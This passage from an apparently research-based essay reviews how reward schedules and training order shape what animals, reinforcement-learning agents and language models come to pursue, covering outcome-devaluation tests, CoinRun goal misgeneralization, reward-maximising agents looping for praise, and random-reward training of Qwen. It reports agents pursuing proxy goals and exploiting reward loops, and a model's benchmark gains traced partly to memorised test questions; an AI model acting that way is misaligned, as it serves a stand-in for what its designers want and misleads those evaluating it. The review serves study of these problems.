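Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if the animal does it because it wants the outcome, and *habitual* if the surroundings trigger it whether or not the animal wants the outcome. Adams and Dickinson devised the standard way to tell them apart, the *outcome-devaluation test*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets. The researchers then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats them. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn the pellets' new value during the test. A goal-directed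 rat presses less than it would for food it still wants. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), rats press less for the unwanted pellets after moderate training but keep pressing for them after long training.

The test distinguishes a rat that has learned "press the lever" from one that has learned "press the lever when pellets are worth having". The training reward doesn't distinguish them, because a rat that is always hungry during training earns the same food under either policy. The lamp created the same kind of tie for the corridor robot. If the schedule affects which policy the rat learns, the training optimum doesn't determine that effect.

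Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams reported in 1983 that ratio schedules tended to produce goal-directed lever pressing in rats, while interval schedules tended to produce habitual pressing. A 2012 study found the same contrast in mice that could choose between two levers that paid different foods. After the researchers devalued one food, mice trained on ratio schedules pressed its lever less, while mice trained on interval schedules pressed both levers about equally.

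In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* (2013), Gremel and Costa ruled out differences between individual animals as an explanation by training each mouse on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. After devaluation, healthy mice pressed less in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. Mice with damage to part of the premotor cortex kept pressing in both settings. The damage didn't change how much they ate.

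However, the two kinds of schedule usually differ in more than their rule. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that under commonly used settings, mice on the ratio schedule made about 25 presses per reward, while mice on the interval schedule made about 5. The interval mice also got rewards more than five times as often. The researchers therefore adjusted the ratio schedules until both kinds took the same number of presses per reward, at each of three levels of hunger.

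After a week of training, each mouse took the test twice, once after an hour with the sugar solution it had worked for and once after an hour with ordinary chow. The schedule now made no detectable difference to how the mice responded to devaluation, but the order of the tests did matter. The hungriest mice on the interval schedule pressed 9.0 times a minute in the first test and 4.3 times in the second, probably because they had learned during the first that the lever no longer produced a reward. The devaluation had worked, since mice that could eat both foods afterwards preferred the one they hadn't just had.

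This result weakens the classic contrast but doesn't overturn it. None of the groups clearly pressed less for the food they had just filled up on, so there was little goal-directed pressing for the schedule to affect. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) note in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* that interval schedules have typically produced habits more readily, even when researchers matched the probability of reward or the amount of training.

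Hu and colleagues' rats often stayed goal-directed on interval schedules through long training. The rats worked on two levers that appeared in turn, each delivering a different food. Rewards became available every 15 seconds on average on a rich schedule and every 90 seconds on a lean one. Sessions were equally long, so the rich group earned about 1,400 rewards and the lean group about 470. After the researchers paired one food with nausea, only the lean group pressed less for it.

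The researchers then swapped the totals, so that the rich group earned 470 rewards and the lean group 1,400. This time, rats pressed less for the devalued food under both schedules. A habit had appeared only when rewards were both frequent and very numerous. The evidence is thin, because each group had only 12 rats and the difference between the groups' responses to devaluation in the first experiment was not statistically significant. Still, predicting which rats would form a habit would require knowing the rate of reward, the total number of rewards and the number of levers, as well as the type of schedule.

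### Attempts to create habits in people

When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the evidence, only one experiment had shown that repetition turns people's actions into habits. Its participants learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come to that side, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for it. The group with 99 trials was no more likely to press it than the group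 with 6. The other attempts used a loud noise, a task with rewards, and two repetitions of the original snack experiment.

Later researchers have had more success inducing habits in people. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a phone game during daily life, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had more practice and earned more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), researchers brought out inflexible responses within about an hour, though they had to exclude around half the participants in one version and 30% in another.

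In the simplest form of the learning-trajectory view, each reward strengthens the action a little, so more rewards should produce stronger habits. In people, this prediction holds only in some tasks. A version in which a reward's effect depends on what the learner was attending to is consistent with these results, but it predicts less.

### When rewards are rare

Schedules also affect how long animals keep responding after rewards stop. Animals that earned food for only some of their presses usually keep pressing for longer than animals that earned it every time, which psychologists call the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. The two groups have different evidence that food has stopped, which could explain the effect even if rare rewards don't build a stronger attachment to the action. A single failure shows that something has changed if every press used to produce food. But if each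 press had a one-in-ten chance of producing food, ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time anyway, so it is reasonable to keep trying.

Rarer rewards don't always make behaviour more persistent either. In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues trained rats on a rich lever and a lean lever that delivered the same food. When the food stopped, the rats kept up a larger share of their usual pressing on the rich lever than on the lean one, although the rich lever had given them only a third as many rewards in total.

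The gap between rewards has a more regular effect on how fast animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone and then gave them a drop of sugar water, whether or not they licked in anticipation. Mice that waited about a minute between drops needed 94 rewards on average before they began licking at the tone, while those that waited ten minutes needed 8.8. Both groups learned after about the same total time, so the extra rewards in the first group did not make those mice learn sooner.

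The rule held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes. If $T$ is the time between rewards and each reward teaches an amount $kT$, a training period of length $D$ contains $D/T$ rewards, and the total learned is

$$\frac{D}{T} \times kT = kD$$

which doesn't depend on $T$. At gaps of an hour the rule broke down, because the mice needed 3.6 rewards where it predicted 1.3.

Several control groups ruled out simpler explanations. Mice that received only six rewards a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per reward as mice that received fifty, so fatigue or a full stomach didn't cause the slow learning. Spending an extra 55 minutes in the apparatus afterwards didn't significantly help the six-reward mice. Adding other tones during the ten-minute gaps didn't slow learning, and adding drops of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly, so learning speed seems to depend on the gap between rewards of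 the same kind.

Leaving out rewards at random had the same effect as spacing them out. When only half the tones led to sugar water, mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. These mice ended up licking less than half as often as those rewarded every time, although the tone caused a similar release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward.

Burke and colleagues couldn't reproduce the rule with a standard temporal-difference model, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates at every moment. The rule did fit a model they had proposed earlier, which uses each reward's arrival to learn about the events that preceded it.

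Final performance matters here as much as learning speed. Mice with one-minute and ten-minute gaps between rewards finished training at about the same average lick rate, roughly four licks a second. The spacing changed how much the mice learned from each reward but not their average final performance, which is what the optimal-policy view predicts. However, individual mice varied more in the one-minute group, and two of the nineteen in that group never learned.

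### Rewards as messages

In all these experiments, a machine delivered the rewards. People who hand out rewards themselves use them differently, according to *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked volunteers to train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into a garden. After each step, a volunteer could respond on a scale from a mild shock (scored −1) to treats (scored +1), with scolding, no response and praise in between.

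A teacher who expects the dog to collect as much reward as possible should avoid rewarding loops, as the designers of the bicycle agent learned. But 36 of 39 volunteers gave rewards that added up to a positive total for at least one loop, judging by their own answers about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would like. A six-step circuit up the path and back through the garden earned an average of 1.20 points. Many volunteers rewarded each correct step and punished each wrong one, as if to say "yes" and "no". A similar number rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

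Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train dogs controlled by real learning algorithms. Some algorithms maximised reward. The others treated each response as evidence about the policy the teacher had in mind, which we can write as

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a policy the teacher might want, $h$ is the history so far, and $f_i$ is the teacher's response to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. This learner takes praise for a step forward to mean that the step was right, so it has no reason to go back and repeat it.

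Both kinds of dog learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that inferred the teacher's intention reliably went into the house. The reward-maximisers walked around collecting praise. Their teachers' bonus depended on the dog's performance, yet they didn't cut the rewards for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. Simulated teachers who gave rewards mainly for entering the house taught every algorithm successfully, so the task was not too hard.

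The loops change the optimal policy, so these rewards are mistakes on both views. The comparison also suggests that a learner can use a reward as information about what somebody wants, which neither view emphasises. The same praise then leads to different behaviour depending on how the learner interprets it.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Ho and colleagues' result applies most directly to artificial agents, because the learners that went round in circles were ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, including Q-learning. A designer who trains a reward-maximiser on people's step-by-step praise should expect it to loop too.

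Researchers can also use the devaluation test on artificial agents. They can train an agent, stop its updates, change what an outcome is worth and see whether its behaviour changes. For some agents, the result is predictable. The corridor robot's policy takes in only the cell it occupies, so with its updates stopped it would walk to a dock that no longer charged it, whatever schedule it was trained on. A planner that used an up-to-date reward function would change course immediately. The schedule could matter for a network that also takes in information about what is currently wanted, because such a network may or may not learn to use that information. Even in people, it is doubtful that habits correspond to algorithms without planning. An exploratory analysis in the 2023 phone study found that learning without planning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, although it is usually assumed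 to go with habits.

The numbers from animals don't carry over to reinforcement learning programs. In a policy-gradient method with a fixed learning rate, the size of an update doesn't depend on the time since the last reward, so removing nine rewards in ten would usually slow the agent's learning. Hunger also complicates the comparison. Chevée and colleagues found that hungrier mice pressed faster, especially on ratio schedules, and reduced their pressing more sharply from one test without rewards to the next. A program's reward doesn't lose value as the program collects more of it unless the designer builds that in.

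Laboratory animals also have to discover the task by acting, whereas a language model has been trained on text about tasks, tests and rewards before its first reinforcement update. The model may therefore be able to interpret a reward as a message, which a mouse can't do.

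## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

Researchers can repeat a simulated agent's entire training and change only one feature of the reward. Most such experiments measure how well the agent does the task it trained on or a close variant. Fewer test what the agent has come to value, by putting it in situations where goals that called for the same actions in training call for different ones.

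### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues, who surveyed experts about trial and error, also tested whether a reward that suits one learner suits another. They used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry except on the step after it eats, and it can eat only if it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The designer wants the agent to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function here assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

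They generated 5,196 such functions, leaving out some that plainly favoured staying at the water, and trained ten Q-learning agents on each. Then they ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger over all of training, changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05, and 0.07 between discounts of 0.99 and 0.8.

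The second figure is hard to interpret because changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, yet the rewards that worked well at one rate were hardly more likely than others to work well at the other. Some of this may be noise, since ten runs give only a rough average, but particular reversals persisted over more runs. With one reward function, agents trained by DDQN, a neural-network relative of Q-learning, averaged about 28 steps per episode without hunger, while agents trained by A2C, a policy-gradient method, averaged about 3.

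The 30 experts worked on this same grid, and 16 of them wrote a reward with the wrong optimal policy. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All but one added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward for not being hungry. Eleven of the 16 faulty rewards had the right optimal policy when food and water were in adjacent corners but not when they were in opposite corners. Most experts scored each situation by how good it seemed on its own, and few mentioned how rewards add up over an episode. One expert's reward made it optimal to stay at the water and drink forever.

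Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their reward, meaning that they had tried but not submitted a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert rejected a reward that gave about 28 steps per episode without hunger under DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2. But "clearly better" required a gain of only four steps per episode, and a gain under any of the three algorithms counted, so 68% probably overstates the practical problem.

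These results concern performance only. They show that how easy a reward is to learn from depends on the learner. Someone who holds the optimal-policy view can accept this as a fact about engineering.

### A humanoid robot with two kinds of shaping

In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at whatever speed and turning rate they commanded. The robot's baseline reward was for following the commands, with penalties for jerky, wasteful or unsafe movement. They added hints to keep the torso upright, keep the body 0.6 metres above the ground, and hold the legs straight and symmetrical. One version rewarded good posture directly at every step. Another used the same hints as potentials, so the robot gained reward when its posture improved and lost reward when it got worse.

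Earlier studies, mostly in grid worlds and other simple systems, had found that potential-based shaping greatly speeds up learning. Jeon and colleagues ran each version ten times and found only a marginal gain in speed. Potential-based shaping did make the results more consistent. At the end of training, the variance between runs was 0.95 with potential-based shaping, 1.91 with direct hints, and 2.03 with the baseline reward alone.

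Potential-based shaping also made the hints much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the potential-based versions worked about equally well across that range. Heavily weighted direct hints made the robot favor posture over running. The direct hint to keep the torso upright did the most harm, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. The shaping theorem predicts this contrast, since a direct hint changes the optimal policy more as its weight grows.

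The potential-based version was not quite the one in the theorem. Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping formula because including it made training unstable. As the learning algorithm used a discount of 0.99, the hint they actually gave was

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is true potential-based shaping, and the rest is a direct hint at a hundredth of the strength, so the optimal policy was probably almost the same as under the baseline reward.

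The robots trained on the baseline reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell on fast turns, while the robots with potential-based hints ran normally. Jeon and colleagues think the inward stance helped the robots stay upright early in training and then persisted. If they are right, two rewards with nearly the same optimum produced different gaits because the robots learned in a different order. Longer training might have removed the difference. In any case, an awkward gait is a flaw in skill, and both groups' behavior was still aimed at running as commanded.

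### Sparse rewards first, dense rewards later

A series of "toddler-inspired" experiments tests the effect of reward order. They draw on a classic study by the psychologist Edward Tolman. Rats that first explored a maze without food did better, once food appeared, than rats that had found food there from the start. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried a similar schedule on artificial agents in *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, and Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *From Sparse to Dense*.

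The agent receives the sparse reward only when it gets very close to its goal. The dense reward adds a potential-based bonus for approaching the goal. The experiments compared agents that kept one reward throughout training with agents that switched rewards early in training. The table gives some of the average scores, where higher is better.

| Reward schedule | Robot arm | Lunar lander | Third goal in a maze |
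| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse throughout | 0 | 142.5 | 57.3 |
| Dense throughout | 64.2 | 139.7 | 57.5 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 1/12 of training | 65.5 | 138.7 | 63.6 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 2/12 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 3/12 | 94.2 | 168.9 | 57.6 |
| Dense, then sparse (best of three switching times) | 0 | 142.4 | 57.3 |

In every task, some sparse-to-dense schedule performed best. But the best time to switch differed between tasks, and a poorly timed switch removed the advantage or turned it into a disadvantage. The latest switch was best for the arm and the lander, but for the third goal in the maze it was no better than a dense reward throughout. Picking the best of three schedules after seeing the scores also overstates the method's advantage, especially with as few as six runs per condition.

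Park and colleagues also claim that these agents generalise better. For example, agents that started with a sparse reward did best in a first-person maze with wall textures they had never seen. This is generalisation of skill, because the agents were still looking for the same goal. The experiments don't test whether the schedule changes which goal an agent pursues.

Park and colleagues explain this by saying that the switch moves the network to a *wide minimum*, a region where small changes to its parameters do little harm. The measurements only weakly support this explanation. In the lunar lander task, the sharpness of the minimum (lower is wider) was 7.5 for the best schedule and 8.7 for a dense reward throughout, with a spread of three or four around each. Another sparse-to-dense schedule had a sharpness of 1,232. On the arm, the agents with a sparse reward throughout had the lowest sharpness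 but scored zero. Park and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful updates.

Early experience can also do lasting damage. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They paused after its first 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, the robot still hadn't recovered. The researchers call the tendency to overfit early experience the *primacy bias*.

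In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly, but a new network that started with the failed agent's stored experience soon approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected adequate data, but its network couldn't learn from them. Nikishin and colleagues reduced the bias by periodically resetting the last layers of a network, or sometimes the whole network, to new random values while keeping the stored experience. On a set of robot control tasks, this raised the typical score from 501 to 656.

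The reward function never changed in these experiments, so it can't explain why one network failed and another succeeded. Early updates clearly had lasting effects, as the learning-trajectory view requires. But the lasting effect was an inability to learn, caused by how often the agent reused its first data, which isn't a property of the reward.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on learned goals uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to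 the end.

The agent did pick up some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then retrained the agent with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. With a share of 2%, the agent missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

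The reward was for getting coins, not for reaching the ends of levels, but the rewards the agent received in training didn't distinguish the two. Something other than the reward therefore determined which one the agent learned to pursue, and its goal couldn't be inferred from the reward function alone. Moving a few coins left the reward function unchanged but changed the training data, so an agent that ran past a coin now sometimes received no reward.

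This remedy is consistent with the optimal-policy view, as is moving the lamp in the corridor. So CoinRun is strong evidence against equating an agent's goal with its reward function. But Langosco and colleagues didn't vary the reward's scale, delay or density, so their results aren't evidence that these properties affect what an agent values.

Different parts of one agent can learn different stand-ins for the coin. The training algorithm, PPO, uses an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

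In another environment used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. An agent trained with twice as many chests as keys collected every key even when there were twice as many keys as chests. They suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned a reward. If so, the sparse reward helped cause the wrong goal, but testing this would require training on the same levels with a denser reward.

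### How many exceptions are enough

The 2% figure doesn't hold in other environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three mazes in which a mouse can learn the wrong goal. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. They varied the share of training levels that separate the two goals from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two mazes and about 1% in the third.

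These failures differ from the original CoinRun result because the intended policy now earns more reward than the wrong one. If the cheese is worth 1 and is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always finds it averages about 1, while a mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can end with either policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the fraction of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the optimum, a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level can count as approximately optimal.

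Their remedy also changes the levels without changing the reward. An adversary picks levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it soon trains on many such levels. They prove that if the worst-case regret is within a small margin of its minimum, the agent's score is also within that margin of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels.

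When 1% of the levels in the corner environment were separating levels, every regret-based method tested taught the mouse to find the cheese. The strongest version computed the best possible score exactly, and it worked in all three environments with as few as one separating level in 100,000. The adversary can go wrong when it has to estimate that score. In the environment with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. The approach also requires the designer to generate levels that separate the goals and to reward the agent correctly on them.

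### Goals left over from earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the order of rewards affects an agent's values. Brown and Young trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal, and 96 trained on a first goal and then on a second, for three million steps each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour and shapes that no agent had seen.

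The agents had consistent preferences between objects, although training didn't require this because they had never had to choose. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs of objects to give each object a score for each agent, the way chess federations rate players. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

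The formulas for the toy robot that reached for trash also show how this can happen. Suppose the weights are now for an object's colour and shape, and training on red crosses has raised the weights for "red" and "cross" to 2 each. The new goal is a red diamond, which the agent already approaches 88% of the time because it is red. With a learning rate and return of 1, its first success adds only 0.12 to the weight for "diamond". If the agent had trained on blue crosses instead, it would approach the red diamond half the time, and the same success would add 0.5.

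Brown and Young use a related method to predict agents' preferences from their training history. They simulate a few variables that change in whatever direction would earn more reward, an idea partly inspired by models of associative learning in animals. The predictions are accurate even for kinds of training sequence that the method wasn't fitted to. So the agents' values depend on the course of training, but in a fairly regular way.

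Some of that regularity comes from the network and the images as well as the reward. Brown and Young's agents mostly generalised by shape. Langosco and colleagues had trained a similar agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, but it generalised by colour. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Agents with the same second goal finished training on identical rewards but had different preferences, which supports the learning-trajectory view more directly than any of the performance results do. However, the stages rewarded different goals, so this is not a comparison of two ways to reward one task. Each training sequence also had only one agent, so chance could explain any single reversal, and the patterns across the whole group are better evidence.

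### Good policies from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting during training. Li, Misra and colleagues (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) replaced the true rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often hopped better than the policies that had produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

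Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions whose consequences the data don't cover. In effect, the agent maximises its reward subject to the constraint of staying within situations in the data. If the reward is zero everywhere, the agent only has to satisfy that constraint. Second, the data have a useful bias. The recordings stopped whenever the robot fell, so the longest ones show good hopping, and the agent has to keep hopping to stay within the data.

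The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. In a simulated cheetah running task, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't require running well. At best, agents with wrong rewards did about as well on this task as agents that imitated the data. Agents with wrong rewards also did worse on datasets from a mixture of policies, which offer many ways to stay in familiar situations. The algorithm matters too, since one of the five algorithms failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking task.

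These experiments measure performance and safety, not values. They show that a reward function can be a very poor guide to behaviour, since the robot still hops when trained on the reward multiplied by −1, which favours bad hopping. But the results are consistent with the optimal-policy view if the objective includes the penalty for leaving the data, because the hopping robot is close to optimal for the reward and penalty combined. Li and colleagues stress that agents which collect their own data lack this protection against a wrong reward. So when a language model improves while learning from random rewards on its own answers, there must be another explanation.

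## Experiments that train language models on random rewards

If a coin toss decides the reward, every policy has the same expected return, so every policy is optimal. Neither the optimal-policy view nor the middle position gives a reason to expect any particular change in behaviour. The agent may still drift, because each toss causes an update. But if many runs drift in the same direction, the cause must be the update rule, the training questions or the starting model, since the average reward is the same for every behaviour.

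In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already trained on a lot of mathematics. At each step the model answered 64 questions 16 times each, and the training method, GRPO, compared each answer with the others to the same question. Only the rule for giving a reward of 1 differed between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They tested it again after 300 steps.

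| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in accuracy on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | +27.1 points |
| That same answer, using only questions where it was wrong | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer with its final result in a box | +13.8 points |

The third row is as surprising as the coin toss, because its optimal policy is to give wrong answers to the training questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured reasoning that was mostly sound. An answer also had to be complete and readable to match a rewarded answer.

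Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a random reward was 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1%, and it stayed the same when the chance was zero. Among the nonzero chances, the frequency of rewards affected the speed of the rise much more than its size. At 0.1%, only about one group in 63 contains a reward, so on average a single question per step produces an update.

Most other models, including Llama and OLMo models from other developers, gained little from random rewards or got worse. A smaller Qwen mathematics model improved, but more slowly.

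### Code that the model can't run

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, along with the code's supposed output, although it had no way to run the code. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers in words alone. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to about 96%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

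Shao and colleagues also encouraged the habit directly by making each answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python. This raised the untrained model's score by 15 points but lowered a Llama model's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Under correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first and then declined as its reasoning in words improved, so correct rewards seem to have taught the model something beyond its old habit. Rewarding answers only for not repeating themselves also helped the Qwen mathematics models, which suggests that code wasn't the only useful habit.

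The starting score of 49.4% is a weak baseline. Putting a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question raised the untrained model's accuracy to 68.8%, nearly as high as after training on random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list the study among those whose starting scores disagree with standardised evaluations. Shao and colleagues themselves say in the February 2026 revision of their abstract that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

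### Does the update rule favour old habits?

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is *clipping*, a limit on how far GRPO can change a word's probability using one batch of answers. Let $\rho$ be the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage. For each word, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

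where clip replaces any value outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. Once $\rho$ passes 1.2, updates that would raise it further have no effect, but updates that would lower it still count. Below 0.8, only updates that would raise it count.

With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while $\rho$ is between the limits. Outside the limits, the remaining pushes all move a word's probability back towards its starting value. This affects common and rare words differently. A word that starts at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, and clipping then pushes it down. A word that starts at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so clipping can push it up but never down. Over many updates, the model's most common outputs could therefore become more common.

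To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One of these was to make only one update per batch, so that $\rho$ never left the range. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable gain. Some runs still reached high accuracy, while others got worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same model in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculated that the main part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping is too weak to provide a useful signal.

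The size comparison isn't decisive, because the main part of the update under random rewards is noise that mostly cancels over time, whereas a consistent bias adds up. In one dimension, the total effect of a bias matches that of noise 17 times its size after about $17^2$, or 289, updates, and these runs were at least that long. The runs without clipping are better evidence against the explanation, although results varied so much between runs that the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

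Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the model's answers were. Variety fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in either case, so reduced variety can't be the whole explanation for the accuracy gains. They also showed that random rewards affect variety even without clipping. When a policy chooses between two answers, its choices become less varied on average if each answer's initial probability is between about 18% and 82%, and more varied if the probabilities start outside that range.

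### Test questions in the training data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had been trained on questions from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. From the partial text alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of questions and gave the right answer to 53.6%. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could reproduce the rest of any question from a test released in 2025. Together, these results are strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

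Wu and colleagues then built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily, until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at five steps and almost none at ten. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

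On their account, random rewards help the model retrieve answers it has memorised. This is compatible with the clipping explanation, because the words of a memorised answer have high probabilities, which clipping can push up but not down. Shao and colleagues' results also fit the memorisation account. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but gains from all the flawed rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the same account. It reports that training on incorrect rewards raised the accuracy of a newer Qwen model, while Llama and OLMo models didn't improve at completing truncated questions.

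However, the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Its answers are long decimals, and a model that can't run code may have no habit that helps much with them. So the lack of a gain there doesn't prove that every gain on MATH-500 came from memory.

### Are stronger models more likely to gain?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that usually answers correctly. Suppose $n$ of 16 answers are right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct checker gives the right answers a total advantage of

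$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{16}\right)$$

while a coin toss gives them zero on average. The difference is the damage. It is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. Random variation in the damage is also smaller in the second case, which could explain why stronger models improved more smoothly.

This doesn't explain why a model would improve at all. The formula gives the same damage for 2 right answers as for 14, and a coin-toss reward gives right answers no advantage on average, whatever the model's ability. Chen and colleagues also prove that in stronger models, less of the damage comes from groups where mistaken rewards outnumber mistaken refusals, but this difference doesn't push a model towards right answers either.

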